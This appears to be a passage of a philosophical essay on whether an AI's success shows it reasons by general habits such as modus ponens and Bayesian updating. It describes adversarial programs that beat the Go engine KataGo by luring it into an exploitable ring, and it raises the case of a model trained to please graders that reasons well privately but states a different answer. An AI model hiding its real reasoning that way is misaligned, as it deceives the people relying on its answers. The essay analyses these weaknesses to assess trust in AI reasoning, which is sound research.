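Models can also become more successful without the habit. The Gemma copy trained on correct answers improved from 37% to 61% on flights, even though changing its beliefs about the customer had almost no effect on what it recommended. On Hägele and colleagues' hardest questions, larger models were right more often but no more consistent when they were wrong. The correlation of 0.91 comes from models with at most 15 billion parameters and no training as assistants, and Imran and colleagues advise caution in extending it to larger and more capable models.

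## What an AI's competence tells us about its inferences

Few people who use an AI system can study its activations, so most have to judge its reasoning by its results. One argument for trusting the reasoning of a very successful system runs as follows:

1. Modus ponens and statistical updating help with a wide range of tasks.
2. Training strengthens whatever helps a system succeed.
3. So a highly capable AI system will have both habits.
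4. Habits are general, so the system will also use them in situations that its training did not include.
5. So people can rely on its conclusions in those situations, even if they cannot check them.

The first step is plausible, although ruling out possibilities or counting clues sometimes works just as well. The second needs a qualification, because training can strengthen only what helps with the tasks it includes. Suppose a system is trained on a million questions, 100 of which are about one obscure subject. If it reasons well about everything else but always fails on that subject, it loses only 0.01% of the marks. If the training leaves the subject out, it loses no marks at all.

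A defender of the argument can reply that a general mechanism is simpler than the same mechanism with an exception added, so we shouldn't expect training to add one. That is a good reason not to expect an AI to resemble Schechter's thinker, who uses modus ponens on every subject except narwhals. But an AI might never acquire the general mechanism if a cruder one gives the right answers throughout its training.

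### A Go program with a blind spot

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program just to beat it, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but loses to human amateurs.

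The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. More search helps only a little. With ten million search steps per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

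KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply. They also tried two defences of their own:

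- They put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive attackers. It learned to beat each of them, but a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of its games. When KataGo searched eight times as long, this attacker won only 4%.
- They built a new Go program on a transformer, in case the fault lay in the type of network KataGo uses. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

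Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against its equal may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. They also note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the trick. The novice can take a general conditional, such as "if your stones form a ring, check whether your opponent can surround it", and apply it to rings of any size. KataGo cannot learn from a verbal explanation, and its practice with some rings did not carry over reliably to others.

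Language models can learn from sentences, but they fail to apply some general principles. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested six language models by having them evaluate chess positions without pawns, and then the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. The remaining pieces move the same way in every direction, so the rotation should not affect the evaluation. Yet for every model, at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs of evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other. Language models are not known for playing chess well, so this does not show that a superb player would make the same mistake. But even a weak player who applied the principle would have given matching evaluations.

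A system can fail in particular kinds of cases and still be useful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person. Similarly, KataGo is still an excellent opponent for anyone who doesn't know the trick that beats it. Its record is a good guide to how it will do in ordinary games, but not against someone looking for its weaknesses.

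### Whether success is evidence at all

Some critics conclude from cases like KataGo's that an AI's behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless we have a theoretical reason to think the AI has that ability. Rushing (2024) argues in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* that this rule has an absurd consequence.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system has a general mechanism for applying conditionals. With the mechanism, it has a 60% chance of reasoning reliably with new conditionals, and without it, no chance, so the overall chance is 30%. Suppose also that if we knew it had the mechanism, passing a certain test would raise the 60% to 90%. The critics' rule implies that when we don't know whether it has the mechanism, a pass should leave the overall chance at 30%. That is possible only if the pass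 lowers the chance that the system has the mechanism from 1/2 to 1/3, since 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Passing the test would then be evidence against the mechanism, and failing it would be evidence in favour.

Success on a test does seem to be some evidence that a system has a general mechanism for an inference, as Rushing says. The evidence is weaker the more likely a system without that mechanism would be to succeed too. If systems with the general mechanism pass a test 99% of the time and systems with a shortcut pass it 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system has the general mechanism by only 1.1. If the shortcut works only 10% of the time, because the test uses unfamiliar conditionals, a pass multiplies those odds by almost ten.

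### Immovable on one question

A system can have both habits and still never change its mind about a particular question. For example, an AI might be certain that the earth is 6,000 years old. A geologist could tell it that if radiometric dating is reliable, the earth is billions of years old. The AI could accept this conditional and conclude by modus tollens that radiometric dating is unreliable. This inference is valid, and Bayes' rule never lowers a credence of 1. The AI could still design medicines and manage a power grid, because the age of the earth hardly matters to either.

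Developers could accidentally produce such a system by always rewarding the same answer to a sensitive question. So even if every capable AI shared our inferential habits, we could not assume that evidence would persuade it on every question.

### Training on human text as a shared cause

Imran and colleagues found that larger language models respond to evidence in a more Bayesian pattern. This might be because Bayesian updating makes models more capable, but the updating and the capability could also both come from human text. A larger model absorbs more from its training text, including the ways people respond to evidence and the facts and skills that improve its test scores. Bayesian updating and test scores would then increase together even if the updating did not improve the scores, and we could not expect them to increase together in a system that learned in some other way.

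Carlsmith thinks early training on human text plausibly gives AI systems many human-like concepts. Researchers who look inside the models often find concepts they recognise, though he warns that they are more likely to notice these than unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason he mentions for the resemblance is that some concepts match real divisions in the world and would be useful to any system trying to understand it.

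Systems that learned without human text can help us decide between these explanations. Small transformers trained only on symbols from a hidden Markov process still developed something close to a Bayesian observer's credences, so human text isn't necessary for learning to update in roughly this way. The objection is more serious for modus ponens, because those networks never had to apply a stated conditional, and the language models that do apply them learned from people who use modus ponens all the time.

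### Being able to reason well and being disposed to

In another essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith discusses how AI systems will extend our concepts to situations we have never faced. He wants them to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which requires both the capability to reason this way well and the disposition to actually do it. He expects the capability to come eventually without special effort, since a system that is better than people at everything will be better at this too. He is more concerned about disposition, because a system could know how people would extend a concept and still do something else.

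The same distinction applies to modus ponens and updating. Like the doctor who can prove Bayes' theorem but misleads her patients, an AI might have the ability to update but not the habit, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that customers liked. Exams mainly measure the ability. To learn about the habit, we have to see how a system reasons when nothing indicates a test of its reasoning.

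A defender of the practical argument can point out that training on real tasks rewards systems for using their abilities, not just having them, when the reward depends on getting the right answer. But if the reward depends on pleasing a customer or a human grader, training may encourage a system to reason well privately and then give a different answer.

Carlsmith also suggests that some kinds of reasoning are more likely than others to be common to all rational beings. He says one might expect such beings to converge on similar practices in science and mathematics. He thinks different alien species would plausibly also converge on ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because some ways lead to better predictions. Ethics may be different, because there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether we may use pigs in medical experiments.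 We might still care that an AI extends them in our way, and teaching it to do so would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics. Carlsmith leaves open whether ethics has objective answers, and thinks much of philosophy may be clear reasoning applied to harder subjects.

This contrast supports the practical argument for logic and prediction, where mistakes tend to have consequences that training can penalise. But it doesn't imply that ethical reasoners use different rules of inference. Two people who disagree about the pigs can both use modus ponens correctly. One accepts the premise "if an animal can suffer, we may not experiment on it", and the other rejects it.

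### From questions we can check to questions we cannot

Developers can train a system on questions whose answers they can check, but they may most want its help with questions whose answers they can't. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether good reasoning would carry over from the first kind of question to the second. Human reasoning seems to have carried over in this way, which is one reason for optimism. For example, we think that stars continue to exist after they have moved too far away for us ever to see them. We reached this answer through a general ability to reason, which our ancestors evolved without being rewarded for getting such questions right.

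The post also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different standards of reasoning. One might put more weight on intuitions, for example, and another on simplicity. The developers would then see which AIs did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask those AIs the questions whose answers nobody can check.

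Bentham's Bulldog raises several doubts about this. Success on checkable questions may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Careful reflection might only make mistaken beliefs more consistent. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

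The example of the stars is convincing because the same physics explains the stars we can see. It gives less reason to think that an AI with a good record in physics would be right about ethics. Shulman's plan also runs into the "grue" problem, since two standards of reasoning could agree on every question we can check and disagree on the rest. The post suggests that agreement between different AIs would be a sign that they had found the truth. Such agreement would be good evidence if the AIs had learned independently, but much weaker if they had all learned from the same human text.

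### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes 300 inferences in a test and gets all of them right. If it fails on a fraction p of such inferences, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

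The system may still fail about 1% of the time, which would mean about 10,000 mistakes in a million similar inferences. To bring the upper limit on its failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need to run about three million trials without a failure.

A best guess would differ from this limit. Someone who starts with Laplace's uniform prior over failure rates would put the chance of a mistake on the next inference at 1/302, or about 0.3%. But both figures assume that the trials are independent and that later uses resemble them. We may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one problem than from a single trial. If a system's mistakes are all about a subject that comes up once in 10,000 questions, 300 random questions have a 97% chance of missing that subject. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training a program to look for one, and a long run of ordinary games would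 not have revealed it.

### Checking the conclusion instead of the reasoner

Sometimes we can rely on an AI's conclusion without trusting the way it reasons. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and applying it to a proof of A is modus ponens. The checker verifies each step by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the author found the proof by careful reasoning or by luck. Schechter's aliens, who see Fermat's Last Theorem in one step, would have to supply the intermediate steps before their proof could pass the check.

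On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI included Lean proofs of many results and warned that some of the others could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

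OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A model that can produce hundreds of research papers can therefore still get a sign wrong, and one such mistake can spread to everything that depends on it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

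Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose an AI tries to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but the formal version accidentally omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime. Lean will accept a proof of this trivial result, so somebody still has to read the statement. A formal proof also does not show that a result is new or important. Outside mathematics, people often disagree about the premises, and Lean cannot check whether those are true.

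We can also check forecasts without knowing how a system made them, by waiting to see what happens. This works well for frequent events but is slow for rare ones. Suppose one AI gives a certain disaster a 1% chance each year, and another gives it 0.1%. After ten years without a disaster, the odds in favour of the second AI's figure have risen by only about 9%. Carlsmith suggests testing a system's reasoning about the future on short-range forecasts, or on old ones whose outcomes we know. He points out that ethics provides no such feedback. We can find out how moral opinion has changed, but we can't infer from this whether it has improved.

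### Why shared inference does not bring shared values

Two AI systems believe that if the operators open a dam, the valley below will flood, and they learn that the operators will open it at noon. Both conclude by modus ponens that the valley will flood. One system's goal is to protect a village in the valley, so it sends out a warning. The other's goal is to irrigate the rice fields there, so it does nothing. Neither system got its goal from the inference or the evidence.

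Good reasoning can correct some values. If a system wants a dam open only because it thinks the flood will help the fish, evidence that the flood will kill them should change what the system wants. But this works because the system already cares about the fish. The same evidence gives a system that doesn't care about them no reason to want the dam closed. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes this independence of goals from intelligence.

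Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand what "honesty" means without being motivated to be honest. But he argues that AI systems may be more likely to acquire human-like motives because they learn human concepts early in training. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. An AI has the concept of honesty before its developers start to shape its behaviour, so they can try to make it care about honesty itself. If he is right, systems that learn from human text may come to share some of our values as well as our habits of inference. This would be because of the text, though, so a system that learned to infer well without it would lack this advantage.

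Systems that start with the same values may still apply them differently. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict how a person will respond to each way of putting a question. Whatever wording it chooses, it knows how that wording will influence the answer, so it has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Our concept of manipulation developed among people who could not make such predictions, and it may not be enough to decide this. Two AIs could start from that concept, make no mistakes in logic or probability, and still disagree about what they may say.
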